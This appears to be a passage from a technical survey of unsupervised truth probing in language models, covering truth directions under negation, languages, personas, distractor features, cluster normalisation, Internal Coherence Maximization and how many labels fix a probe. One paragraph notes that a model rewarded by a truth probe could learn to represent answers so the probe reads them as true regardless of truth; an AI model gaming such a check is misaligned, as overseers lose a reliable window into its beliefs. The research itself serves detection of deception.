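*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found that true and false statements separate along one direction for ordinary sentences and along another for sentences negated with "not". Both directions lie in a plane spanned by a general truth direction and a polarity direction, which reverses on negated statements. The finding held for several models from 2023 and 2024, including Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B.

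Two different truth directions don't rule out an invariant one. In the small model that Vicidomini studied, the truth directions for ordinary and negated sentences were more than 90 degrees apart (cosine similarity −0.415), yet their sum classified negated statements well. For two vectors of equal length at this angle, the squared length of their difference is about 2.4 times that of their sum, which fits Vicidomini's finding that the top axis on mixed data followed polarity. An invariance term would penalise that axis and favour the general direction.

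In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether the general truth direction might be a mixture of features, such as the XOR of "true" and "in French". That XOR matches truth on English text but is the opposite of truth on French text. The lead author replied that they could not rule this out, though the direction had carried over to new topics, new kinds of statement and lies that a model told in realistic scenarios. The only way to guard against such a mixture is to vary the other feature, which in this example is the language.

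*The Geometry of Truth*, a 2023 paper that Sam Marks co-wrote, trained probes on statements that one number is larger than another and tested them on "smaller than" statements. Accuracy was 7% on Llama-2-13B and 55% on the 70B model. When the training data included both kinds of comparison, the probes reached 97% on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) ran the same tests with a classifier that used only the wording of the statements. It scored 0% on the "smaller than" statements and 49% on the Spanish ones. The probes' success with Spanish words therefore does not come from shared vocabulary, but their failure on "smaller than" looks much like the classifier's.

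The direction also changes with the layer. For *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4. But from layers 4 to 10 they misclassified almost all negated statements, and they classified both kinds correctly only in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. The shares were about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction dominated in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane with two directions is a stage in the model's processing. An experimenter who trained on ordinary statements at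 layer 7 would see excellent accuracy and miss the reversal.

### Tasks and instructions

Invariance across wordings helps little if the model stores truth differently for each subject. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on simple facts carried over to negations and to two facts joined by "and", but much less to statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Some information about truth was therefore present, but the first probe used the wrong direction. In arithmetic, probes trained on a single operation did much worse on two or three.

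Other studies disagree about how general truth directions are. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes generalise well, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes trained on one task often fail on others, but that training on more than 40 datasets helps. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested 16 models and concluded that common probing methods do not give a reliable direction that transfers. It also found that models do not encode truth and falsehood as opposites, and that a third signal marks statements that are neither, such as claims about invented cities. A model may support neither such a statement nor its negation, but the consistency term of CCS would penalise a probe that gave both a low probability.

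*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an idea that could reconcile these results: models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from a single domain to many. A probe trained on one domain may then pick up a narrow direction and fail elsewhere, even though a general direction exists. Probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and probes trained on sycophancy failed on factual truth, but training on all the domains together still found a direction that worked across them. This is encouraging for invariance, which also depends on one direction working everywhere. However, these probes were trained with labels in every domain, whereas an invariance term only requires the answers to match.

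Instructions had a surprisingly large effect on the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared the direction for bare statements with the direction for the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular. Directions from differently worded instructions closely resembled each other. When the researchers kept the question but removed "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements, so the question alone doesn't explain the change. An unrelated instruction followed by "Answer:" also moved the direction, though less. Adding "Answer:" may have this effect because the activations there already represent the word the model is about to write.

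An invariant probe can exist even when the truth directions in two settings are perpendicular. If truth varies along u₁ in bare statements and along u₂ after an instruction, a probe with the weights u₁ + u₂ works in both settings, provided that nothing else in the data varies much along either direction. But a label-free method has to match the signs of the two directions, because the probe u₁ − u₂ also separates true from false in each setting, with opposite orientations. Negation consistency cannot exclude this second probe, but the invariance term does, because the probe would give different answers to the two versions of each question.

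The instruction may also change what the model works out. Farquhar and colleagues tested three prompts on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla and got better results when the prompt asked for a literal reading that avoided common myths. They argue that such details shouldn't matter to a method that detects knowledge. The facts don't depend on the prompt, but a model may evaluate a claim more carefully when the prompt asks it to, and CCS can only find an evaluation the model has made.

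### Languages

In earlier work on model outputs, *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) tested 12 models on TruthfulQA in English, Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish, and found smaller gaps in truthfulness between languages than expected.

Ahmad and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on models' activations to predict whether claims in each language were true. The average AUC was 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages, so the information was nearly as easy to read in those languages as in English. The models' own verdicts scored lower, at 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the others. The most extreme case was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, whose verdicts on Arabic claims were almost random (0.523) although a probe reached 0.871.

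Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the model stores truth in a differently oriented space for each language. They took 750 claims with their translations, calculated the rotation that best maps the activations in one language onto those in English, and applied it as the model ran. For Arabic on the small Llama model, the AUC of the verdicts rose from 0.523 to 0.841. Matching the claims with the wrong translations before fitting the rotation lowered the average score from 0.820 to 0.621. The improvement therefore depends on knowing which texts have the same meaning, and invariance assumes this knowledge. Calculating the rotation needs no truth labels, although the researchers used labels to choose the layers.

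The rotation aligns everything the activations contain, including common belief and any other rival to truth that the model represents in both languages. It can help a probe give the same answer in English and Arabic, but it cannot determine which feature the probe should read.

Differences in what a model has learned in each language are a more serious problem. If a model has learned a fact in English but not in Arabic, its internal representation of whether a statement is true differs between the two versions. Suppose this happens on one question in ten, with two versions of each. A perfect reading of that representation would then have an average invariance penalty of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. A feature that is easier to detect, such as whether a statement is about something pleasant, might be the same in both languages and have no penalty. With a large λ, the loss would be lower for that feature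 than for truth.

### Speakers and personas

Changing the speaker is a more direct test, because it can separate what a model represents as true from what a character would say. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical characters. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They used a truth probe to score statements like this on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

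Prompting made Llama 3.3 70B take on every character's identity but hardly changed which statements the probe scored as true. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character also had little effect. Two deeper kinds of training had a larger effect. Open Character Training teaches a model a written description of a character's values and outlook. The other kind uses a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, and makes the model behave badly in general. This result is called emergent misalignment. The table shows how much each raised the probe's scores for false statements that fit the character or, for emergent misalignment, that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

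| Training | Rise in truth score | False claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

The two deeper methods also rotated the truth direction. Its cosine similarity with the original was about 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after Open Character Training, so a probe fitted before such training may need refitting.

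The results for prompts support the use of invariance. If a prompt changes the character but leaves the truth score almost unchanged, an experimenter can have the model answer each question as Darwin, as a modern biologist and with no character assigned, and penalise any feature whose answers differ. The scores still depended slightly on the character's beliefs. In all 15 cases, the prompt lowered the scores of falsehoods the character would have believed by less than it lowered the scores of falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to tell these two groups apart, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. Directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, but the result at least gives no sign that the truth probe was detecting the character's opinions.

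Their truth probe was trained on 800 true and 800 false statements, so it had labels to distinguish the truth from the character's opinions. A label-free method with varied speakers would have to distinguish them without that help. It could rule out Darwin's belief in the aether because the modern biologist doesn't share it, but it couldn't rule out a mistake that every character in the set would make.

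## Salience and simplicity as tie-breakers

A misconception that every speaker shares can pass tests of negation, logic and invariance as well as the truth does. When several labellings tie, a method that returns a single probe needs another criterion to select one. Salience and simplicity are two criteria that might favour truth. Salience is how strongly a feature shows in the activations, for instance how much of their variance it explains. Simplicity can mean that a probe for the feature needs only small weights, or that the feature has a short description.

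### Rescaling a distractor

The four questions from earlier show how salience decides a tie. Suppose the activations have one direction for truth and a perpendicular one for Alice's opinions, each combined with the answer word, as CCS requires. After centring, the "Yes" text of a question has the value 2 or −2 along the truth direction and 3 or −3 along Alice's. The "No" text has the opposite values, so the two texts differ by 4 along the truth direction and by 6 along Alice's.

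| Question | Difference along truth | Difference along Alice | Alice, after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Q2 | −4 | 6 | 3 |
| Q3 | 4 | −6 | −3 |
| Q4 | −4 | −6 | −3 |
| Sum of squares | 64 | 144 | 36 |

PCA returns the direction with the largest sum of squares, which here is the direction for Alice's opinions. If we halve her values, PCA returns the direction for the truth instead, although nobody's answers have changed. Halving her values doesn't change the lowest possible CCS loss, because a probe can double its weight on Alice's direction to compensate.

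Gradient descent trains a CCS probe by starting from random weights and repeatedly adjusting them a little to lower the loss. The probe has weight w₁ on the truth direction and w₂ on the Alice direction. If the constant b is zero, the two outputs of a pair always add up to one, so training only has to make the probe more confident. The scores of the four "Yes" texts are then ±2w₁ ± 3w₂, and the term with the larger absolute value determines the sign of each score.

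Suppose Alice's part is larger. Increasing |w₂| then moves every score away from zero. Increasing |w₁| does so on two questions but moves the other two scores back towards zero, where the loss is steeper. So |w₂| grows, |w₁| shrinks, and the probe ends up with Alice's labelling. If the starting weights are independent draws from the same normal distribution, this happens with probability

1 − (2/π) × arctan(2/3) ≈ 63%

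After we halve Alice's values, the probability is 41%. Rescaling therefore reverses PCA's result but only changes the odds for CCS. When a dataset has two prominent features, CCS probes should split into two groups. Burns and colleagues kept the probe with the lowest loss out of ten. This usually makes the larger feature even more likely to be selected, because a probe that follows it gets closer to outputs of 0 and 1 in the same number of steps.

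### Small weights and short descriptions

In this example, a preference for small weights gives the same ranking as variance. To output 0.99, a probe needs a score of about 4.6. That takes a weight of 1.5 on Alice's direction or 2.3 on the truth direction, so a penalty on large weights favours Alice's. After the halving, Alice's direction needs a weight of 3.1, so the penalty favours the truth direction.

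The scale of activations along a direction can be an accident of how the network stores information. A later layer can compensate for small activations with large weights, so a low-variance feature may matter as much to the model's computation as a high-variance one. Collin Burns therefore found it odd to care about high-variance directions, and this was one of his reasons for moving from PCA towards CCS.

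Shorter descriptions seem less arbitrary, but a description's length depends on the language it is written in. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds first examined after the date. "Green" looks simpler to us because the definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) would need the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

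The same thing happens with truth and Alice's opinions. Let c be the correct answer, a Alice's answer, and d a feature that is 1 when the two differ. Each of these is the XOR of the other two:

d = c ⊕ a,  a = c ⊕ d,  c = a ⊕ d

In a language with words for c and d, Alice's opinion needs a compound description, "the truth, except where Alice is wrong", but in a language with words for a and d instead, the truth needs one.

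A theorem from the theory of algorithms shows that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a fixed amount. This limit helps when two candidates differ greatly in complexity, but truth and common belief might differ by only a few bits, and the fixed amount could be hundreds of bits.

Goodman's answer was to prefer words that people had already used successfully in predictions. For a language model, one could similarly base simplicity on the network's own representations and call a feature simple if a linear probe can read it directly from them. Whether truth is simple in this sense is then an empirical question, and the answer can differ between models and layers.

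### Random words and Alice's opinions

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues tested which feature label-free methods find when an experimenter adds a prominent distractor. They used Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. The data were film reviews (IMDb), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and short texts to sort by topic (DBpedia). They ran CCS, PCA and k-means with 50 random seeds each, using untrained probes as a floor and a classifier trained on the correct labels as a ceiling. The original and modified versions of each experiment differed only in the prompt.

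In the first experiment, which used the random words "Banana" and "Shed", the CCS probes for Chinchilla on film reviews split into two groups, as in the calculation above, while PCA and k-means mostly followed the random word. On DBpedia, the correct choice was more prominent than the random word in the same model's activations. PCA and k-means did well on the correct answers there, and CCS sometimes found one feature and sometimes the other. Both results fit the idea that these methods follow whichever feature is more prominent.

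T5-11B showed a different failure on DBpedia, where the label-free methods scored close to chance although the classifier trained with labels solved the task. The activations contained the answer, but apparently not prominently enough for a method without labels to find it.

In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, the prompt stated her opinion, which the researchers chose at random, then asked what the model thought. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's sentiment poorly. This time the CCS probes did not split into two groups. In a plot of the three largest principal components, the texts separated first by Alice's opinion and then, within each group, by the review's sentiment.

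In the third experiment, described earlier, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla followed Alice's wrong answers about companies, while PCA and k-means remained accurate. The prompt described Alice's dislike of capitalism and gave three examples of her naming a text's topic, but the model had to infer her opinion on the final text. Half of the texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's orientation using only the texts on other topics, so they could not flip a probe to improve its accuracy on companies.

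| Distractor | Chinchilla-70B | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, film reviews | PCA and k-means follow the word, CCS splits | similar, with lower accuracy | more resistant, but some CCS probes follow the word |
| Alice's stated opinion | one statement is enough | one statement is enough | a clear effect takes several statements |
| Alice's implied opinion | almost half of the CCS probes follow Alice | probes mostly detect whether a text is about a company | accurate on all topics |

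The instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, was the most robust. The researchers had to repeat Alice's stated opinion about five times, with sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive", and even then the CCS probes were split. They suspect that instruction tuning is the reason. This is plausible, since T5-FLAN-XXL and T5-11B share an architecture, but it compares only two models. They also suggest that luck played a part. In the third experiment, the largest principal component for T5-FLAN-XXL separated the two answer choices and another separated companies from other topics, and they think the order could easily have been reversed.

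It is unclear what the Alice probes track. Farquhar and colleagues' caveat about word matching applies to the second experiment but not to the third, because there Alice hasn't yet given an opinion on the final text. But each text in the third experiment ends with a sentence of the form "Alice says Choice 1". If the prompt has established that Alice gets companies wrong, her wrong answer makes that sentence true, so a probe that predicts her answer might be detecting the truth about what she says. Even on this reading, the random starting point, rather than the CCS loss, determined whether a probe answered the question about the topic or the question about Alice.

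### How close principal components come to CCS

The earlier estimate of 97–98% compares CCS's 2022 average of 71.2% with 69.2% for PCA on the pair differences and 69.8% for the search for a direction with two humps. These ratios make the methods look slightly more alike than they are, because guessing already gives 50%. Above that baseline, CCS gained 21.2 points and PCA gained 19.2, or 91% as much. Still, the two-point difference is smaller than either standard deviation (3.2 for CCS and 4.7 for PCA).

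One suggested explanation for the remaining gap is that CCS can adjust a constant, b, that PCA lacks. But b drops out when CCS compares the two outputs of a pair, so it can affect the answers only by changing how training proceeds.

The two methods also tend to give the same answers. Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods' predictions question by question and found more agreement in every case than independent methods with the same accuracies would show. The comparison is fairly weak, because two quite different methods might both fail on the hardest questions.

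Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, give a more direct reason for the similarity. The variance that PCA maximises includes a covariance term that works like negation consistency, as in the earlier discussion of VINC. They point out that the other two terms work like CCS's confidence term, because they are large when the scores are far from zero. Along the truth direction in the example above, the scores are 2 and −2 or the reverse, so the variance of the difference is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, where the 8 comes from the covariance. For a feature with the same score on both texts, the variance of the difference would be 4 + 4 − 8 = 0.

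The two methods have similar weaknesses because a prominent distractor that takes opposite values on the two texts of a pair scores well under both objectives.

### Is truth simpler to decode than its rivals?

If label-free methods tend to find the most salient or simplest feature, they will find truth whenever truth is that feature. In 2022, Paul Christiano and Collin Burns discussed why truth might be the most salient or simplest feature.

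Christiano argued that reporting what a model represents as true may be simpler than producing answers that merely look true. The second task uses the same knowledge but adds the step of working out which answer would get the lowest loss, for instance by predicting what a human labeller will accept.

Burns also argued that representing truth helps a model predict text, because a statement that follows a series of true statements is more likely to be true. He extended the argument to questions beyond human knowledge. Suppose a prompt contains many such questions with correct answers, and the model can work out those answers. A good predictor should continue with more correct answers, which requires representing which answers are correct. Burns expected future models to represent truth in much the same way as current models represent sentiment, which also helps them predict text.

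Their argument is weakest for text predictors. A model that learns from human writing has to predict what people say, and it may do so early and store the result prominently. If so, the extra step in Christiano's comparison adds no complexity to a probe, because the model has already carried it out. Truth and common belief also agree on most questions, so tracking common belief brings much of the benefit that Burns describes. He thought a separate representation of truth would still be useful on some texts, but it need not be more salient than the representation of common belief.

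The 2022 results do little to settle this. Christiano was not surprised that CCS could match the model's own answers, because he expected the activations to contain clear features close to what the model was about to output. He thought doing better than those answers was stronger evidence. CCS did so by four points on average, which he estimated to be about half the gain from a probe trained with labels. He found the labeled probe's gain hard to interpret too, because labels can also teach a probe what the task is.

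Experiments with added distractors, such as those in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), show that truth is not always the most salient feature. Salience can also mislead without an added distractor, as on the COPA questions, where the leading direction tracked whether an event was pleasant. The most salient feature depends on the questions and the prompt as well as on the model, so an argument about how models store truth can't guarantee that truth will be the most salient feature on a particular dataset.

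Salience could also change if developers used the probe in training, for example by rewarding a model whenever the probe classifies its answers as true. The model can earn more reward by giving true answers, or by representing its answers so that the probe classifies them as true whether or not they are. A regularity that holds in an ordinary model may therefore not hold in a model trained this way. Burns agreed that this concern applied to his method as it stood, but thought it would already be valuable to read the beliefs of a model that wasn't training against the probe.

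### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues use salience to find distractors and remove them, rather than relying on truth to be the most salient feature. Their method averages the activations of the two texts in each contrast pair and sorts these averages into clusters. Within each cluster, it centres the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately and divides them by their standard deviations. It then runs CCS or PCA on the result.

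The earlier model of the activations shows why this can work, once we add the correct answer c to Alice's opinion a and the answer word v. Each is +1 or −1:

φ(x) = a·A + c·C + v·V + av·M + cv·T

M is the distractor direction and T is the truth direction. The two texts of a pair have opposite values of v, so their average is a·A + c·C. If A is much longer than C, clustering the averages separates the questions on which Alice says yes from those on which she says no. Within the first group, a is always 1, so all the "Yes" texts have the same term av·M, and subtracting the mean of those texts removes it. The term cv·T varies within the group, so it remains. Rohin Shah had found it unclear how further normalisation could remove the distractor without also removing truth, and this procedure is one way to do it.

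In their main experiments, Laurito and colleagues used film reviews and Mistral-7B. The table gives average accuracies on the sentiment of the reviews.

| Distractor | PCA | PCA with clusters | CCS | CCS with clusters | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 51% | 81% | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 68% | 69% | 56% | 77% | 85% |

The method helped a lot with random words, and it also helped on five other models. With Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but hardly changed PCA. The distractors were generally less harmful than in 2023. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes followed Alice's stated opinion, although most scored near chance on the reviews. The researchers could not reproduce the effect of Alice's implied opinion on three models, where CCS was accurate with or without their method. The tendency to follow a particular distractor therefore varies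 considerably between models.

Cluster normalisation still depends on an assumption about salience. If C were longer than A, the clusters would separate the questions by their correct answer, and centring would remove truth and leave Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the averages must not contain information about the answer, and say that in practice they seem not to. That may not hold for film reviews, where a model can work out the sentiment before it reaches the answer word.

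The method also has difficulty with a distractor that is usually right. If Alice is right about half of the questions, subtracting the cluster means leaves the truth term intact. If she is right about 80% of the questions in each cluster, 64% of the truth term's variance remains, which may well be enough. If she is right about 99%, only about 4% remains. The method is therefore better at removing random words than at separating truth from a belief that is nearly always correct.

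Laurito and colleagues do not claim to solve the harder problem of distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. They asked Mistral-7B about common misconceptions using an ordinary prompt, one that instructed it to avoid myths, and one that attributed the answers to a careful professor. PCA reached 66% accuracy with the first prompt and 79% with each of the others. Cluster normalisation did not change any of these figures.

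### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues' method, introduced earlier without its name, is called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for labels directly instead of training a probe on activations. For a set D of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, Wen and colleagues define the score

U(D) = α × [log P(y₁ | x₁, the rest) + … + log P(yₙ | xₙ, the rest)] − I(D)

P is the probability a pretrained model gives a label when its prompt contains the other examples with their labels. The sum of logarithms measures what the paper calls mutual predictability. I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

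No computer can check all 2ⁿ labellings of a large dataset, so ICM starts from a few random labels and searches step by step. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability given the existing labels, and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in U and T gradually decreases. Early in the search, accepting some changes that lower U helps ICM escape from poor labellings.

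The repair step matters because the score penalises contradictions only lightly. In the first version of the paper, Wen and colleagues start with α = 50. The formula as written counts each contradictory pair twice, so avoiding one improves the score as much as a log-probability gain of 2/50 = 0.04. Raising the probability of a single label from 50% to 52% has about the same effect.

Wen and colleagues compared Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels with ones trained on correct labels. The two did equally well at judging solutions to school mathematics problems. At judging answers to TruthfulQA questions, ICM's labels worked as well as correct ones with the 70-billion-parameter model but moderately worse with the 8-billion one. On the Alpaca dataset, where the task was to judge which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, ICM's labels worked better than crowdworkers' labels. The assistant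 based on Claude 4 Sonnet scored higher than its human-supervised counterpart on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and coding.

When Wen and colleagues removed ICM's check for contradictions, results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended by giving every example the same label. Starting from labels that were all wrong reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, because the search could correct them later. They also added random errors to correct labels until these were only as accurate as ICM's. Prompting the model with ICM's labels gave substantially better results. They suspect this is because ICM's errors fit the model's understanding of the task.

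The researchers designed one task to be impossible for ICM. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because a model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The researchers conclude that the method can't elicit a concept unless it is salient to the pretrained model.

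### How much of ICM's success comes from mutual predictability?

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried several simpler procedures to find out which parts of ICM are needed (*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*). In one, the model labels some examples without help, and these labeled examples are included in the next prompt. Repeating this twice came close to ICM's reported results on several tasks. On Alpaca and the mathematics problems, training on the model's first answers after removing contradictions worked almost as well as training on correct labels.

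*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that prompts with randomly labelled examples closed 53–93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. On these datasets, examples seem to help largely by showing the model what kind of task to do. Correct labels still made a difference on the mathematics problems, where accuracy plateaued at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with correct ones.

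Shrivastava and colleagues found problems with some of the original comparisons. The consistency rule for TruthfulQA had used the correct labels to determine which answers to a question must share a label. If a question has six candidate answers, this leaves two possible labellings instead of 64, and a model that is sure of one answer gets the other five right automatically. The original prompts also ended with an extra space, which may have lowered accuracy. On the blog posts, the model reached about 75% without any examples and about 78% with correct ones. Wen and colleagues had reported roughly 65% without examples. ICM therefore had much less hidden ability to bring out than the first results suggested.

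They also had trouble reproducing ICM itself, despite confirming the settings with its authors. On Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without correct labels would not know when to stop. The published accuracies provide less evidence for mutual predictability than they first seemed to, though none of this shows that it is a bad objective.

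### What mutual predictability identifies

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the objection that many prominent features satisfy simple logic. It excludes most of the false labellings that have a CCS loss of zero, because most of these are effectively random, and a model can't predict one random label from the others. The next table gives scores for some labellings of 100 questions, using invented probabilities. Each score is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities, before multiplying by α.

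| Labels | Probability of each label, given the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0.5 | −69.3 |
| Correct answers, if the model gets 10 wrong | 0.9 for 90 labels, 0.1 for 10 | −32.5 |
| The model's own answers | 0.9 | −10.5 |
| Common belief, if the model predicts it more confidently | 0.95 | −5.1 |
| "True" for every question | 0.99 | −1.0 |

Labelling everything "True" scores highest, and ICM produced this solution on Alpaca when run without its check for contradictions. Among the other labellings, the correct one scores lower than the model's own, because the model assigns low probability to ten of the correct labels. So the objective recovers, at best, the model's own judgments about what is true. This fits the finding that ICM's errors do less harm than random ones.

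The objective scores common belief above both whenever the model can predict it more confidently. Checking for contradictions doesn't help if the belief is consistent. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* gives this as a reason to doubt that such methods would bring out superhuman knowledge, since they may fail where human beliefs are consistent and salient but wrong.

The wording of the prompt gives truth an advantage, but perhaps only at the start. Suppose the model initially assigns odds of 99 to 1 that "True" means true rather than "commonly believed". On a question where common belief is wrong, a label that follows common belief might have a probability of 0.9 under the "commonly believed" reading and 0.1 under the "true" reading, so each such label multiplies the odds of the "commonly believed" reading by nine. After three of them, the odds are 9³ = 729 to 99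 in favour of common belief. With hundreds of labels in the prompt, the initial preference hardly affects the score.

The poems may also show that salience to the model can determine which labelling the search reaches, even when another labelling scores just as high. If a model can learn from labelled examples that the better poem is always the one about the sun, those labels also predict each other well and have a high score. ICM didn't find them, probably because nothing in the prompt or the first few labels led the search to them.

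## How many labels are needed to pick out truth

When an objective leaves several labellings tied, checking the answers to even a few questions can be enough to choose between them. How many labels this takes depends on how many candidates remain and where they disagree. A handful of labels can break some ties, but others can't be broken by labelling easy questions, no matter how many are labelled.

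### Labels for the sign

Suppose a method has found the right axis, so that only the global flip is left. The experimenter picks a question at random, looks up the answer, and orients the probe so that it gets this question right. If the correctly oriented probe is 90% accurate, it is wrong about the chosen question 10% of the time, and the experimenter then orients it backwards. With three labels, the experimenter can choose the orientation that agrees with at least two of them. This fails only if the probe is wrong about two or three of the questions, which has probability

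3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The table gives the chance of a wrong orientation for probes that would be 90% and 70% accurate the right way round.

| Random labels | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 7.8% |
| 21 | under 0.001% | 2.6% |
| 31 | under 0.001% | just under 1% |

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy in 2022, so a user of a typical probe from that time would have needed about 30 labels to be 99% sure of its orientation. If a probe has accuracy a and the user has an odd number of labels m, the chance of choosing the wrong orientation is at most (2√(a(1−a)))ᵐ. Each added label lowers this bound by 40% for a probe with 90% accuracy, but only by about 8% for one with 70% accuracy.

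The calculation assumes that the labelled questions are a random sample of those the probe will be used on, which isn't true if only easy questions are labelled. Vicidomini's axis ranked true sentences above false ones when the sentences were ordinary, but usually did the opposite when they were negated. Labels on ordinary sentences, whether five or 500, would orient that axis correctly for ordinary sentences and backwards for negated ones.

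### Known clusters and unknown names

Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover studied this situation in 1995 for data drawn from a mixture of two classes. According to *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018), Castelli and Cover assumed that the learner knows both components of the mixture and their proportions, but not which class each component represents. The learner then needs labels only to decide between two hypotheses.

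*The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples When the Model Is Imperfect* describes an important result of this early work: in certain regimes, labelled data are exponentially more valuable than unlabelled data. As the table above shows, the exponential arises because each label multiplies the bound on the chance of a wrong orientation by a constant. Extra unlabelled examples typically improve an estimate of the clusters much more slowly.

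Someone who knows the mixture can do better than a majority vote, because a label on a clear case is stronger evidence. If a probe's probabilities are well calibrated, a label on a question where it outputs 0.99 shifts the log-odds of the two orientations by log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6, while a label on a question where it outputs 0.6 shifts them by only 0.4. An experimenter who can collect only a few labels should therefore label the questions that the probe separates most clearly. If a probe with 70% accuracy overall is 95% accurate on its clearest questions, one label there identifies the correct orientation more reliably than a majority vote over eleven random labels.

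All this assumes that the clusters are right, and *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples When the Model Is Imperfect* questions whether realistic data usually fit that assumption. Dan and colleagues weaken it by letting the learner estimate regions from unlabelled data and take a majority vote in each region. They prove that this finds the right names with high probability if the correct class is the most common one in every region. However, their guarantee is looser. For a probe that is 90% accurate in both regions, their bound requires about 47 labels per region to be 99% sure, while the simpler calculation requires five in total.

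A probe that tracks Alice's opinions instead of the truth fails even the weaker condition, because she is right on half of the questions and neither class has a majority. Labels can reveal this failure. On 20 random questions, an axis unrelated to truth will match 15 or more labels in one of its two orientations only about 4% of the time, while a 90% accurate axis will do so about 99% of the time. So checking that an axis is related to truth takes more labels than orienting a good one, but not many more.

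Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) reached a more general and more pessimistic conclusion. Roughly, unlabelled data cannot reduce the number of labels that a guarantee requires without very strong assumptions about how the labels are distributed. In truth probing, the strong assumption is that truth is one of the few features the label-free method returns.

### Choosing among K candidates

Suppose now that a method returns K candidate labellings, one of which is the truth. Each label has two possible values, so m labels can have at most 2ᵐ different outcomes. To single out any one of the K candidates, we need at least as many outcomes as candidates:

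m ≥ log₂ K

Picking out one of 20 candidates takes at least 5 labels, and picking out one of 1,000 takes at least 10. If each candidate can also be reversed, the number of candidates doubles and the minimum rises by one label.

Random labels are less efficient. Suppose every false candidate differs from the truth on at least a share ε of the questions. A given false candidate then survives m random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the chance that any of them survives is at most

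(K − 1)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The next table gives the number of random labels that brings this bound down to 1%.

| Candidates | Rivals differ on 50% of questions | On 10% | On 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 44 | 459 |
| 20 | 11 | 72 | 752 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 110 | 1,146 |

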